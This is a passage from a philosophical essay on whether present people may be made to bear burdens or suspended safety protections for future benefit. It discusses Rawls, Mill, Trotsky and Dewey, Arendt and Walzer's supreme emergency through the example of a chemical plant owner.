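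John Rawls considered this complaint in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), mentioning both Kant's puzzle and Herzen's remark that human development involves a kind of chronological unfairness, because later people profit from earlier people's work without making the same sacrifices. Rawls called such feelings natural but misplaced. Benefits flow in only one direction through time, and since nobody can change that, he thought it was neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns what people do about it.

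This is a good answer to someone who resents the past for having been poor. It does not support someone about to impose a new burden, because that decision is still open. McCloughan adds that Rawls makes Kant's puzzle sound milder than it was. Rawls describes later people as having more of what earlier people had, while Kant's later generations live in peace because of wars that killed their ancestors.

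The complaint is strongest when the people who make the sacrifice are worse off than those who benefit. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century. Asking the present generation to live less safely so that those people can be eight times as rich means asking the poor to give to the rich. But if people in the future would otherwise be worse off than people today, for example because of a poisoned water supply, the same concern for the worse off supports a sacrifice now.

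### A future that never arrives

If people should always give things up for the sake of those who come later, then those who come later should do the same, and nobody ever enjoys the result. Herzen's speaker had this in mind when he called an infinitely distant goal a trap.

Suppose the first generation has 100 units of wealth and needs 10 to survive. Whatever a generation doesn't use doubles before it reaches the next. Giving up a unit always looks worthwhile, because the next generation gets two. The table shows how much each generation uses under three rules.

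| Generation | Pass on all but 10 | Pass on all but 10 until there are at least 300, then pass on half | Pass on 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 48 |
| 3 | 10 | 170 | 58 |
| 4 | 10 | 170 | 69 |
| 5 | 10 | 170 | 83 |

Under the first rule, the fifth generation has 1,300 units and still lives on 10. Each generation correctly predicted that the units it gave up would double once the next generation had them, but was wrong to count this as a benefit, because the next generation was going to give them away too.

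A fixed stopping point solves this problem. Under the second rule, everyone from the third generation onwards lives well, but the first two live on 10 so that the others can have 170. This is Kant's harsher picture of builders followed by inhabitants, so Ivan's complaint applies again. Someone who defends deferral by promising that it will end still has to justify it to the people who live before then. The third rule avoids both problems because every generation uses part of what it has and later ones still become richer.

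The argument against endless deferral works only against a rule that would apply again in the same way. An owner who wants one six-month suspension for one medicine isn't proposing such a rule, at least not openly. Her neighbours should ask what she will say in month seven, when she is likely to have an even better medicine in development. If her reason for the first suspension would justify every later one equally well, she is proposing a permanent change, even if she describes it as a stage.

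Excessive caution can go wrong in the same way. If a developer holds back a useful system whenever another year would make it slightly safer, nobody ever gets to use it. This doesn't happen in Bostrom's timing models, because waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk is falling too slowly. Anyone who asks people to wait for safety should be able to say what would end the wait.

### What a life is worth in itself

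Herzen's speaker rejects the idea that the purpose of an early stage lies in what follows it. Children do grow up, but that doesn't make growing up their purpose, since they also play and enjoy being children. If the purpose of a thing were always whatever comes last, the purpose of every life would be death. Jonas makes a similar point about whole periods of history in his answer to Bloch.

The present has value in itself, as most people agree once someone puts the idea to them, but this alone doesn't rule out sacrificing it for the future. Parents who believe that childhood matters in itself still take their children to the dentist. A utilitarian also believes that every life has value in itself, and for that reason adds lives together and may sacrifice some for others. Herzen's speaker even uses the idea to make destruction easier to accept, since a generation that was complete in itself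 loses nothing if nothing comes of it later. Protecting people from sacrifice also requires something like a right or a side constraint.

The idea does rule out the common mistake of leaving present losses out of the comparison because they belong to a preparatory period. Camus and Popper both saw how easily this happens. If the owner describes the six months as a stage, she may come to treat a neighbour's fear, or even a neighbour's death, as just part of getting started. But the neighbour's life isn't in a preparatory stage, and a year of it is worth as much as a year of anyone's life after the medicine exists.

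### Sacrifices that people rightly make

The critics can't object to all sacrifice for later people, since much of what makes life good depends on it. Parents take extra shifts to pay for their children's education. Researchers spend decades on a disease that may not be cured in their lifetime, and old people plant orchards they may not live to harvest.

These cases are easier to accept than that of the caryatids, who have no say and can't put down the roof. The people who make these sacrifices usually choose them, often get something from them at the time, and can stop. A researcher may love the work whether or not it ever leads to a cure, much as Herzen's speaker hoped people would take pleasure in their work.

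A person's consent can justify a great deal of suffering, but only her own, which is Ivan's point about the mother. A researcher may test a dangerous drug on herself, but her willingness to suffer gives her no right to test it on her neighbour. People who speak of "our generation's sacrifice" often blur the difference between sacrificing oneself and sacrificing others. A generation doesn't consent as a single person does, and the people who call for the sacrifice may not be the ones who make most of it.

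Imposing a sacrifice on people who haven't chosen it isn't always wrong, however. A city may tax all its residents, including those who voted against the plan, to build a sea wall that will mainly protect people who aren't born yet. Most people accept this if the tax is moderate, everyone pays a fair share and those who object can vote again. It would be different if the city paid for the wall by closing the hospital in its poorest district. The size of the burden matters, and so does whether it falls on everyone or on a few.

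### What people owe to the future

Ignoring later people also treats them as if they were nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* considers the objection that future people can't have rights because they don't exist. It answers that they will have rights when they exist, and that acts today can violate those rights. For example, someone who sets a booby trap now can wrong a person who is born next year and later walks into it. The living also have much more power over the unborn than the unborn have over them. They can use up resources, or make their own projects so hard to abandon that later people have to continue them. A generation that suffers for a grand plan may therefore also leave its successors stuck with the plan.

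Popper's claim that no generation should be sacrificed for another applies to later generations as well as earlier ones. So a person who accepts the critique of progress can consistently support strict rules about nuclear waste, even if they raise electricity bills today. Failing to make later people richer is usually less serious than poisoning them, and Jonas's distinction between a terrible and a wonderful future reflects this difference.

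His distinction is useful but not sharp. Disease is already terrible for the people who have it, so the owner can describe the same medicine as the end of a disaster or the start of a better age. The distinction also depends heavily on what people consider normal. If they come to see a world without ageing as normal, every year in which people still age will look like a catastrophe.

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a related argument against some people who work on AI. It claims that many of them lean towards total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of well-being, and might risk human extinction for a future full of happy AI systems. It quotes Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, who says that longtermists' plans for fulfilling the potential of intelligent life might involve replacing humanity with a superior species. Such a replacement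 would make humanity as a whole a stage on the way to the future.

There is little evidence about what these people would do. The commentary relies largely on their ties to the effective altruism movement and on one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior. It concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. As an alternative, it recommends Eigenism, a theory that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. This might protect humanity from replacement by machines, but it could also lead people to care very little about distant human descendants. People don't need such a theory to object to a gamble with the lives of everyone alive, because they can object on their own behalf.

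### Rawls's just savings principle

If later people count and earlier people don't exist only to build for them, there should be a fair limit on how much one generation must give up for the next. Rawls tried to find it by asking what rule people would choose if they didn't know which generation they belonged to. He couldn't use the principle he applied within a single society, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. The first generations are likely to be the worst off, and nothing later people do can help them. The principle would therefore forbid the first generations to save, and everyone after them would stay poor.

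Under Rawls's just savings principle, people ask how much they would be willing to save at each level of wealth if all earlier generations had followed the same rule. Poor generations save little and richer ones save more. Once a society can securely maintain just institutions, it only has to preserve what it has. Rawls thought a society might reach this point well before it became very wealthy. He also denied that the last stage gives the earlier ones their meaning, since each generation has its own aims. He warned that classical utilitarianism could require heavy sacrifices from poor generations for the benefit of much richer ones.

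The principle explains what is wrong with two of the rules in the table. Nobody who might belong to any generation would choose to pass on all but 10 units forever. The rule that stops at 300 is harder to judge. It gives an average of 138 units over ten generations, compared with about 104 under the 60% rule, so someone who cared only about the average would prefer it. Someone who feared being born into one of the first two generations would prefer the 60% rule, because its worst-off generation has 40 units instead of 10. The choice therefore also depends on how much weight people give to the worst position. Rawls gave it great weight, and many economists would give it less.

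McCloughan notes that the principle also depends on the process continuing. Each generation repays what it received from its ancestors by doing something for its descendants. A last generation with nothing left to save for would live off other people's work, and Kant's unease might then be appropriate. Rawls can answer that even this generation would have to preserve its institutions, though that is a much lighter burden than building them.

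The principle has a more serious limitation when applied to safety. It was meant for savings, which require people to give up some comfort, whereas suspending people's protection may kill them. Rawls's question still makes sense here, but people who might be among the dead would presumably be far less willing to accept that risk than to give up income.

### Acceptable and unacceptable deferral

Under this critique, a sacrifice is clearly wrong if nobody ever receives the benefit. It is also wrong if nobody can describe the goal, or if the plan ignores present losses because better times are coming. Even when the goal is clear and the losses are fully counted, a large burden on people who neither chose it nor share in the result needs a much better reason than making richer people even richer.

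The critique permits voluntary sacrifice, moderate saving that everyone shares, and restrictions that keep people now from seriously harming people later. It also allows some unchosen burdens. If the epidemic threatens the town, for example, the neighbours are no longer caryatids, because they would also benefit from the burden they bear. People still disagree about how large a burden may be when all the benefit goes to others. Ivan would allow nothing that leads to a child's death, but a government that followed that principle could not build roads, because some children will die in traffic accidents.

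The patients can make some of these complaints too. If the owner refuses to run the plant because it would endanger her neighbours, she is protecting people who are alive now from a risk she would create. But if she refuses only because keeping the pledge will strengthen public trust in safety promises over the next fifty years, she is asking dying people to bear a burden for the benefit of others. She would then owe them the same explanation she would owe her neighbours for running the plant.

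## Transitional exemptions and whether means change the end

Even if it is fair to make people live through a transition to something better, what they do under a transitional exemption may change what they have at the end of it. Philosophers have mostly discussed this practical problem in connection with governments that restrict liberty and promise more of it later. The owner of the plant would face it too if she asked to run without the shell until the revenue had paid for a new process that could not leak.

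### Despotism for the sake of improvement

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others. He made an exception for children and for what he called backward societies. A despot could legitimately rule such a society if he aimed to improve his subjects and did improve them. Mill's examples were the Mughal emperor Akbar and Charlemagne. Despotism stopped being legitimate once people could improve through free discussion, and he thought every nation he needed to discuss had reached that stage long ago. In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations* he wrote that such peoples had a right to treatment that would prepare them for nationhood "at the earliest possible period".

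Mill requires actual improvement, so a despot who means well and fails has no justification. But nobody can tell at the start whether he will succeed, so he has to govern for years before anyone knows whether he was entitled to. Mill also didn't say who should judge. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and in British India the officials who decided whether Indians were ready to govern themselves would have to leave if they were. British rule lasted 88 years after *On Liberty* came out. Four years after it ended, census takers counted only about 18% of Indians as literate.

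Mill's case for free speech makes the difficulty worse. He held that people may rely on their opinions only while others are free to contradict them, and observed that absolute princes usually feel complete confidence in their own. A despot who silences his critics therefore loses the best means of learning whether his subjects are improving. Mill could answer that a good despot would allow criticism, but subjects who can judge their government look very much like people who can improve through discussion, and Mill held that nobody may rule such people despotically.

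### Limiting liberty for the sake of liberty

Rawls drew the exception more narrowly in *A Theory of Justice*. He gave basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and the right to vote, priority over wealth, so a society could limit them only for the sake of liberty itself. In section 39 he accepted that a society might have to give up part of these liberties to become one in which everyone can enjoy all of them. He repeated in section 82 that denying equal liberty must be necessary for reaching that point. Rawls thought that as people become richer, additional wealth matters less to them and liberty matters more. A government in a reasonably prosperous country therefore can't defend censorship by pointing to faster growth, while one in a very poor country would have to explain how the growth leads to a free press.

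Rawls's example is a group of city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and agree by treaty to enslave them instead. He thought this might be tolerable as a stage if the slavery was not hereditary or too harsh, and he expected the states to move on to exchanging prisoners. The example gives little support to suspending a liberty or a safety commitment. The prisoners had no protection before the treaty, so it takes nothing from them and saves their lives, whereas a suspension starts by reducing the protection people already have. Rawls also required that any unequal liberty be acceptable to the people who have less of it, and Mill's despot never had to meet that condition.

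A. John Simmons developed a fuller set of tests in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), starting from a remark in one of Rawls's later books. A step towards a just society must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to succeed. By success Simmons meant progress towards the just society itself, so a smaller immediate improvement may be better than a larger one if only the smaller one leads there.

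Several of the owner's shortcuts to the leak-proof process fail these tests. She could run the plant secretly and save the revenue, but deceiving the neighbours is not permissible. She could wait for a law that makes every manufacturer pay for the process at once, but no parliament is likely to pass it. If she runs the plant openly and merely intends to save the revenue, her creditors may take it first, so the plan is unlikely to succeed. A cheap patch on the old shell would make the town safer this year, but if it used up the money for the new process, it would prevent the larger improvement in safety.

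The permissibility test rules out the most ruthless shortcuts, because a step that wrongs people fails the test even if the step would achieve its goal. Someone who counts only results will not accept this as a separate test, because she thinks any step is permissible if its results are good enough. The revolutionary defence of transitional exemptions starts from that position.

### A dictatorship that would end itself

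Karl Marx wrote in 1852 that the class struggle would lead to a dictatorship of the proletariat, the class of wage workers, which would be only a transition to a classless society. He said little about how it would work. In 1871 he praised the Paris Commune, the elected council that governed Paris for two months, because voters could recall its officials and paid them workmen's wages. Friedrich Engels later cited the Commune as an example of the dictatorship he and Marx had meant. Engels also wrote that the workers' state would wither away without anyone having to abolish it, because it would have less and less to do once classes disappeared.

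In *The State and Revolution*, written shortly before he took power in 1917, Lenin argued that workers should build a state that would start to wither away immediately. He refused to say how long this would take. The exemption therefore had a condition for ending but no date, and the people in power would decide when the condition was met.

The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin had already attacked the idea of a temporary dictatorship in *Statism and Anarchy* (1873). He predicted that workers who became rulers would stop being workers and would look down on everyone else from the heights of the state. When Marxists told him that the dictatorship would be short, he replied that no dictatorship can have any aim except to perpetuate itself, and that only liberty can create liberty. Marx copied out long passages of the book and wrote comments between them. When Bakunin asked whether all forty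 million Germans would be members of the government, Marx wrote that they certainly would, because the system would begin with self-government in each community. He thought Bakunin would lose his fear of authority if he knew what it was like to be a manager in a workers' cooperative.

Marx's reply works if people can dismiss the dictatorship as members of a cooperative can dismiss their manager. It fails once a party closes the assembly that could dismiss it, as the Bolsheviks did in January 1918. Bakunin's claim that no dictatorship can have any aim except to perpetuate itself is too strong, since some rulers have given up power. It was also an odd claim for him to make, because he wanted a secret organisation of his own followers to steer the revolution as an "invisible" dictatorship.

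One of the Bolsheviks' first decrees, in November 1917, let the government close hostile newspapers. They described the measure as temporary and promised full freedom of the press as soon as the new order was secure. In its 1961 programme, the Communist Party declared the transition complete, saying that the dictatorship of the proletariat was no longer needed and that the state now belonged to the whole people. Censorship nevertheless continued until 1990, and the party remained the only legal one for almost three decades after the programme.

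### Trotsky and Dewey

Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army in the civil war, was in exile in Mexico when Stalin's prosecutors accused him of treason at the Moscow trials. The American philosopher John Dewey headed a commission that held hearings there in April 1937 and cleared him, as Novack (1965) recounts in a Marxist answer to Dewey. Meanwhile, according to New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours*, critics on the left were asking how far Trotsky was responsible for crushing the 1921 sailors' revolt at the Kronstadt naval base, and whether that helped to explain Stalin's rise. The New International (1938), a Marxist monthly, published his answer, *Their Morals and Ours*, in June and Dewey's reply, *Means and Ends*, in August.

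#### Which means qualify

Trotsky held that only an end can justify a means, and that the end must be justified too. His end was to increase human power over nature and abolish the power of some people over others. Asked whether this made everything permissible, he answered that only what "really leads to the liberation of mankind" is. This rules out setting workers against one another, trying to make the masses happy without their participation, and replacing their confidence in themselves with worship of leaders. He compared means and ends to seed and crop, since a person who wants wheat has to sow wheat.

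He judged assassination in the same way. He sympathised with people who killed their oppressors, but thought individual terror useless because no individual can replace a mass movement. In a civil war, however, he thought blowing up General Franco and his staff would be entirely sensible. He called deceiving the masses and staging false trials the greatest of crimes, because they could only prolong the rule of a clique.

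*Their Morals and Ours* also defends a 1919 decree that let the Bolsheviks hold the families of army officers hostage in case the officers changed sides. Stalin took hostages too, and a group of German socialists in exile called both practices barbarism. Trotsky took full responsibility for the decree. He claimed, without giving evidence, that it had led to hardly any executions and that harsher measures from the start would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. He thought the comparison with Stalin absurd because a slave who uses violence to break his chains is not the moral equal of a slave-owner who uses it to put them on.

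#### Dewey's objection

Dewey agreed with more of this than Trotsky's other critics did. He rejected eternal moral truths as firmly as Trotsky and held that only consequences can justify a means. But he pointed out that "end" has two meanings. It can mean the consequences that actually follow, or what he called the end-in-view, the idea of those consequences that guides people while they act. A builder's idea of a house, for example, is an end-in-view that helps him build it. Dewey thought the saying that the end justifies the means has a bad name because people, who may be entirely sincere, let an end-in-view justify what they do and then stop checking what their actions lead to.

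Trotsky had promised to accept only means that really lead to liberation, but he then wrote that the rules of revolutionary morality are deduced from the laws of social development, and above all from the class struggle, "this law of all laws". Dewey objected that this exempted the class struggle from the test of whether it leads to liberation. He compared Trotsky to a doctor who deduces the only possible treatment from a law of biology and so examines nothing further. Even if the class struggle did govern history, that wouldn't show that it ends in liberation. There are also many ways to conduct a class struggle, and only their consequences can show which is best. Dewey concluded that Trotsky had escaped one kind of absolutism by adopting another, though he did not rule out class struggle as a means.

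#### Who had the better of it

Di Basilio, in *Trotsky's Their Morals and Ours, Revisited*, defends Trotsky by arguing that justifying means is what ends are for, and that the only alternative is to trust a supposedly infallible moral authority. He adds that respectable people excuse terrible means whenever those means serve their own ends. Dewey had granted all of this before he made his objection, so the defense doesn't answer it.

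A better defence of Trotsky is that people can't predict consequences without some theory of how society works, and that a general in the middle of a civil war can't wait for a study. Trotsky also sometimes drew on experience, as when he rejected individual terror. Dewey's essay is weaker here because it examines no particular decision and doesn't say what the Bolsheviks should have done in 1919.

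Dewey still has the stronger argument. A theory may suggest which means to try, but the person who tries them has to be able to find out if the theory is wrong, and Trotsky left himself no way to do that. His list of forbidden means was excellent, but he didn't apply it to his own government. Closing an elected assembly and outlawing rival socialist parties seem to be attempts to make the masses happy without their participation, which his list ruled out. Novack reports that Trotsky planned a rejoinder, but other work kept him from writing it.

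Trotsky and Dewey also disagreed about what had gone wrong in Russia. Trotsky saw Stalinism as a reaction against the revolution by a new privileged class in a poor and isolated country, and he mocked the saying that every dictatorship contains the seeds of its own degeneration. Dewey suggested only that the course of the revolution was easier to understand once one saw how its leaders had chosen their means. *Dewey's Critique of Marxism* (Moreno, 1985) describes how Dewey later came to the stronger view that Marxism shares the blame for Stalinism, partly because of its mistake about means and ends.

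Victor Serge, a writer who had worked for the Bolsheviks and later spent years in Soviet detention, took a position between them. His translator notes in *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours* (Serge, 1940) that Serge found germs of Stalinism even in the party's heroic early years. But Serge had also written in 1939 that early Bolshevism contained many other germs, and that it makes little sense to judge a living man by what an autopsy finds in his corpse. The anarchist Wayne Price is more definite in *Our Morals and Theirs*, where he uses Trotsky's phrase about the participation of the masses to argue against him and blames the dictatorship of the party rather than revolution as such.

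The Russian case alone can't settle whether means change the end, because war, famine and foreign invasion might have produced a harsh regime whatever methods the Bolsheviks had used. Anyone who claims that their means changed the end has to explain how.

### How means change the end

Part of the explanation is that an organization's methods affect who leaves and who joins. Suppose half of the 100 workers at the plant are uneasy about running without the shell. If 20% of the uneasy ones leave each year and people who don't mind replace them, only about 26 of the original 50 are left after three years. Nobody has changed their mind, but the workforce as a whole now sees less reason to repair the shell. A secret police force loses its squeamish members in the same way. Trotsky observed that Stalin's bureaucracy had changed the party by executing revolutionaries and recruiting careerists. But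 careerists had a reason to join as soon as the party was the only route to a good job, several years before Stalin controlled it.

People who stay also form habits. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA gradually came to treat damage to the space shuttle's booster seals as normal before Challenger was lost. Engineers had found such damage as early as 1981, but the shuttles kept returning safely. Six months without a release at the plant could have the same effect, although they would be weak evidence of safety. If the risk of a release over that period is 1%, the chance of seeing none is 99%, and if the risk is 10%, the chance is still 90%. Someone who first thought these two risks equally likely should end the six months only 52% confident that the risk is the lower one.

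The transition also needs institutions, and the people they employ would lose out when it ended. Lenin's government founded its political police in December 1917 as an "extraordinary commission", and successor organisations lasted until 1991. Hospitals would soon depend on the plant's medicine, and lenders would expect its revenue. The more useful the medicine proved, the harder it would be to stop making it while engineers installed the new process.

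Finally, a harsh method makes opponents, who then give its users a reason to continue. In 1917 Trotsky called the Kronstadt sailors the pride and glory of the revolution. By March 1921 they were demanding free elections to the soviets, the workers' councils in whose name the party governed. That month the party crushed their revolt and banned organised factions among its own members. Rulers who have imprisoned or killed people have good reason to fear what will happen to them if they give up power. An owner who has hidden a small leak faces a milder version of this problem, because bringing in engineers to replace the process might expose her.

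*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, gives some evidence that methods affect results on a larger scale. It compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or occupying armies. Five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, a country had a 57% chance of being a democracy, compared with less than 6% after a successful violent one. Some of this gap surely exists because people take up arms against the most brutal regimes, where democracy is unlikely anyway. But the gap is so large that the methods probably explain some of it too.

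Gentle means can also fail, which was Trotsky's complaint about moralists. Salvador Allende, the socialist president of Chile, kept elections and an opposition press, and the army overthrew him in 1973. The mechanisms give a reason to expect harsh methods to distort the intended result, but they don't show that milder methods would have achieved it.

### Waiting for the outcome

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty defended a more patient attitude in *Humanism and Terror* (1947). He was replying to *Darkness at Noon*, Arthur Koestler's novel about an old Bolshevik who confesses to invented crimes, and also discussed the real trial of Nikolai Bukharin, whom Stalin had executed in 1938. Merleau-Ponty denied that anyone could choose between violence and innocence. He argued that liberal states had colonies, wars and unemployment, so people could choose only between kinds of violence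 and should prefer a kind that tended to bring itself to an end.

Whether revolutionary violence was of that kind would depend on events that nobody could foresee. Merleau-Ponty compared Bukharin's position to that of Frenchmen who collaborated in 1940. Some of them may have honestly expected Germany to win, but its defeat made them traitors. In the same way, opposing Stalin's policies might turn out to have endangered the country, whatever the opponent intended. Merleau-Ponty thought it too early to condemn the Soviet Union while it could still become a humane society, though he did not claim that it was on its way to becoming one.

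He was right that good intentions don't settle what someone is responsible for. But people who have to decide now can't be guided by an outcome they don't yet know, and it is unclear when the outcome should be judged. An observer in 1945 could point to the victory over Germany, and one in 1991 to a state that had collapsed without withering away. The outcome also depends on luck. A reckless owner whose plant happens not to leak did not make a good decision, and the medicine she produced doesn't show whether the town could have had it more safely. Dewey also wanted to judge by consequences, but by those that people can examine while they can still change course.

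Merleau-Ponty had given up his earlier wait-and-see position by *Adventures of the Dialectic* (1955), where he wrote that revolutions are true as movements and false as regimes.

Hannah Arendt's *On Violence* (1970) contains the best reply to his earlier view, although her main targets were Jean-Paul Sartre and the student radicals of the 1960s. She agreed that violence is a means and needs an end to justify it. But people can't reliably predict the results of political action, so the means they use often matter more to the future than their goals. Violence can change the world, she wrote, but "the most probable change is to a more violent world". The justification therefore becomes less plausible the further away the end is. Almost everyone accepts violence in self-defence, where the danger is present and the end is immediate.

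Arendt also distinguished justification from legitimacy. People justify violence by a future end, whereas power is legitimate because of how people first came together and agreed to act. A good result can't supply that agreement afterwards. If the owner's new process works perfectly, she may have been justified in running without the shell, but she still won't have had the town's permission.

Running a plant without its containment is not violence in Arendt's sense, so her prediction about a more violent world doesn't apply, but her point about distance does. The owner can say fairly exactly what six months of production will yield, but knows much less about what the plant, its staff and its lenders will be like after ten years of waiting for a better process.

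### Transitions that ended

Some authorities have imposed restrictions during a transition and then delivered the order they promised. The Allies who occupied Japan in 1945 censored the press, and banned any mention of the censorship, while they prepared the country for democracy. They held an election within eight months, a new constitution took effect in 1947, and the occupation ended in 1952. But the United States kept Okinawa, where the exemption was most useful to it, for another 20 years.

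South Africa limited majority rule for a few years when apartheid ended. Under the interim constitution of 1993, any party with at least 5% of the seats in the National Assembly could claim places in the cabinet, even if one party had won a large majority. The new parliament also had to write the final constitution according to principles the parties had agreed on beforehand. The Constitutional Court rejected the first text in September 1996 and approved a revised one in December. The power-sharing rules expired in 1999, as planned.

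Taiwan took much longer. Sun Yat-sen, the founder of the Nationalist Party, had taught that China would need a period of "political tutelage" under the party before it was ready for constitutional government. In 1929 the party decided this period would end in 1935. It adopted a constitution only after the war with Japan, suspended important parts of it in 1948, and kept Taiwan under martial law from 1949 to 1987. Voters in Taiwan first elected an entire legislature in 1992, 57 years after the original deadline. In the meantime, the party had imprisoned or executed thousands of people.

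These cases disprove Bakunin's claim that a dictatorship can aim only to perpetuate itself. They don't show how often transitional restrictions end, because they aren't a random sample and cases that ended well are easier to remember. But they do fit the mechanisms. The occupiers of Japan had homes to return to and voters who wanted them back. In South Africa, the parties that made concessions had negotiated the terms, and a court that none of them controlled checked the result. Taiwan had held local elections since 1950, so politicians and voters already had some practice, and the ruling party could expect to survive democracy. The party won the first direct presidential election in 1996.

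In each country, part of the promised order already existed during the transition. The plant's owner could do something similar by paying for the new process from the first month's revenue and letting the town's engineers inspect the work. If she instead spent the time expanding the old plant, the town would have good reason to doubt that the new process was coming, however sincerely she described it.

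## Emergency exemptions and their conditions

Preventing a disaster is a better reason for suspending a safety commitment than securing a gain. Suppose the cooling fails on one of the plant's storage tanks while the shell is still broken. The chemicals inside have a one in five chance of exploding within the week and killing 1,000 neighbours. The owner can use them up by running the plant for two days. At the rate assumed for the six-month suspension, this adds about one chance in 10,000 of a lethal release. Keeping the pledge would endanger the people it protects, and hardly any of them would want her to keep it. The case for suspending it to provide a medicine for strangers is much less obvious, so anyone who wants a suspension has a reason to call the situation an emergency.

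### Walzer's supreme emergency

In the best-known philosophical account of emergency exemptions, *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) asks whether a country may ever deliberately kill civilians to avoid defeat. He answers that it may in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Defeat can mean anything from paying an indemnity to the murder of millions, and only something like the latter meets the second test, though leaders who are losing often claim an emergency. Walzer's model is a Nazi victory. Even then, leaders may not attack civilians while they have another way to fight and win.

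Churchill's own use of the phrase fails these tests. In 1939 he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway to stop Swedish iron ore from reaching Germany. The British laid the mines in April 1940, before the Allied armies had fought a battle, and Walzer thinks they were hoping for a quick victory rather than trying to avoid defeat. Germany invaded Norway the next day and continued to receive the ore.

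Walzer thinks Britain met both tests for about two years after France fell that summer. Its bombers were the only weapon that could reach Germany, and they could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes attacked their target, and only a third of those dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Crews could hit a city but could not reliably hit a factory, and late in 1940 their commanders told them to aim at city centres. Walzer calls the bombing a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". He thinks leaders may make such a wager if they have studied the case closely, taken the best advice and looked for alternatives, and if their sense of danger is neither hysterical nor self-serving. He gives no probabilities, but says the bombing was easier to justify the more certain a German victory seemed without it.

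By July 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, and Churchill said this had opened other ways to win. But the raids continued until the spring of 1945, and most of the roughly 300,000 Germans they killed died in those later years. (Walzer puts the deaths at Dresden alone at about 100,000, but a commission of historians concluded in 2010 that the number was at most 25,000.) Defenders of the later raids said they would shorten the war and save lives overall. Walzer thinks this would not have justified the raids even if it was true, because by then the only questions were how soon the Allies would win and with what losses, not whether they would win.

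This is Walzer's most important claim for future-benefit arguments, and the hardest to defend. For prisoners in the concentration camps, the emergency had not passed in 1942, and victory a month earlier would have saved many of them. Walzer can reply that the raids may not have shortened the war, and some historians think attacks on oil refineries would have ended it sooner. But that reply depends on the facts of the case. His deeper reason is that the survival and freedom of whole communities matter in a way that counting lives can't capture. If the count were what mattered, he says, a large nation would be entitled to do more to save itself than a small one. He admits he isn't sure how to explain the special standing of communities.

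Walzer's discussion of Hiroshima adds a condition that is easier to accept: the harm used to justify an exemption must not be harm that the party claiming it is planning to cause. American planners thought that an invasion of Japan might cause up to a million more American casualties, and meanwhile American planes were burning Japanese cities. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued that nobody in his position could have failed to use a weapon that might prevent all this. Walzer points out that Stimson's own government was planning to cause most of the deaths he wanted to prevent. It had demanded unconditional surrender and could have tried negotiating instead. The owner would be making Stimson's argument if she asked to run the plant openly because she would otherwise run it secretly at night, with fewer staff.

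#### Critics of the exemption

Some theorists reject the exemption altogether. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, contrasts them with writers like Walzer, who allow extreme danger to override the protection of civilians. Those who treat the protection as absolute can point out that the civilians in a bombed city have done nothing to lose their rights. Walzer agrees, and says that killing them remains a crime, but he replies that leaders may sacrifice only themselves, and not their people, to uphold the moral law. That explains why leaders feel pressed to act, but not why people in another city should die to save the leaders' own people.

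Another difficulty is deciding who may claim the exemption. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether a country's enemies could claim it too. If they could, leaders who had started an unjust war could bomb civilians once they faced a bad enough defeat. If only the side with a just cause may claim it, the restriction will stop very few governments, since nearly all think their cause is just.

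*The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if Walzer's supreme emergencies exist, every situation in which a country may justifiably go to war is one. The argument has some force because ordinary wars also kill many innocent people, even if nobody targets them. Supreme emergency would then be the test for fighting at all, rather than an exception for a few desperate moments within a war.

The plant owner doesn't propose to kill anyone deliberately, so she may not need an emergency as grave as the one Walzer requires, but she also can't claim to be defending a nation. His questions about how close the danger is, what else might avert it and who created it still apply to her.

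### Dirty hands

In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) argued that an act can be right and still leave the person who does it guilty, which he calls having dirty hands. He imagines a politician who has always condemned torture and who wins office promising to end a colonial war. Bombs are about to explode in apartment buildings across the colonial capital, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician has him tortured. Walzer thinks we should want the politician to give the order and also to know that he has committed a crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* notes that Walzer later used the same idea, without the name, in his account of supreme emergency.

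Many philosophers find this contradictory. A utilitarian would say that if torture was the best choice, the politician has nothing to feel guilty about, although it may be useful for people to feel guilty when they break good rules. Walzer answers that a person who believes her guilt is merely useful no longer believes she is guilty, so she can't keep feeling it. His example is a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks. A man who thinks the execution is just may properly take comfort in not knowing whether he fired a live round. But if a man who thinks the prisoner is innocent takes the same comfort, he can't have been serious about his belief.

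The contradiction mostly disappears if the guilt is a debt to particular people. Owens's injured holidaymaker may have sufficient reason to stay at home and still owe his companion something. Walzer mentions Nozick's similar suggestion that a person who breaks a moral rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations. An owner who is right to run the plant in an emergency would likewise owe her neighbours an explanation, compensation for their fear and expense, and the repair of the shell as soon as possible.

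Walzer also wants politicians to answer publicly for these wrongs. He objects that Max Weber's tragic politician, who loses his soul for his country's sake, decides for himself how much he ought to suffer. Walzer prefers Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which Russian terrorists accept execution for the murder they commit. But he admits that courts do not usually punish politicians for such acts. After the Second World War, Britain gave several senior commanders seats in the House of Lords but not Arthur Harris, who had run the bombing campaign. Walzer treats the slight as a small and rather unfair substitute for an open admission that the bombing was wrong.

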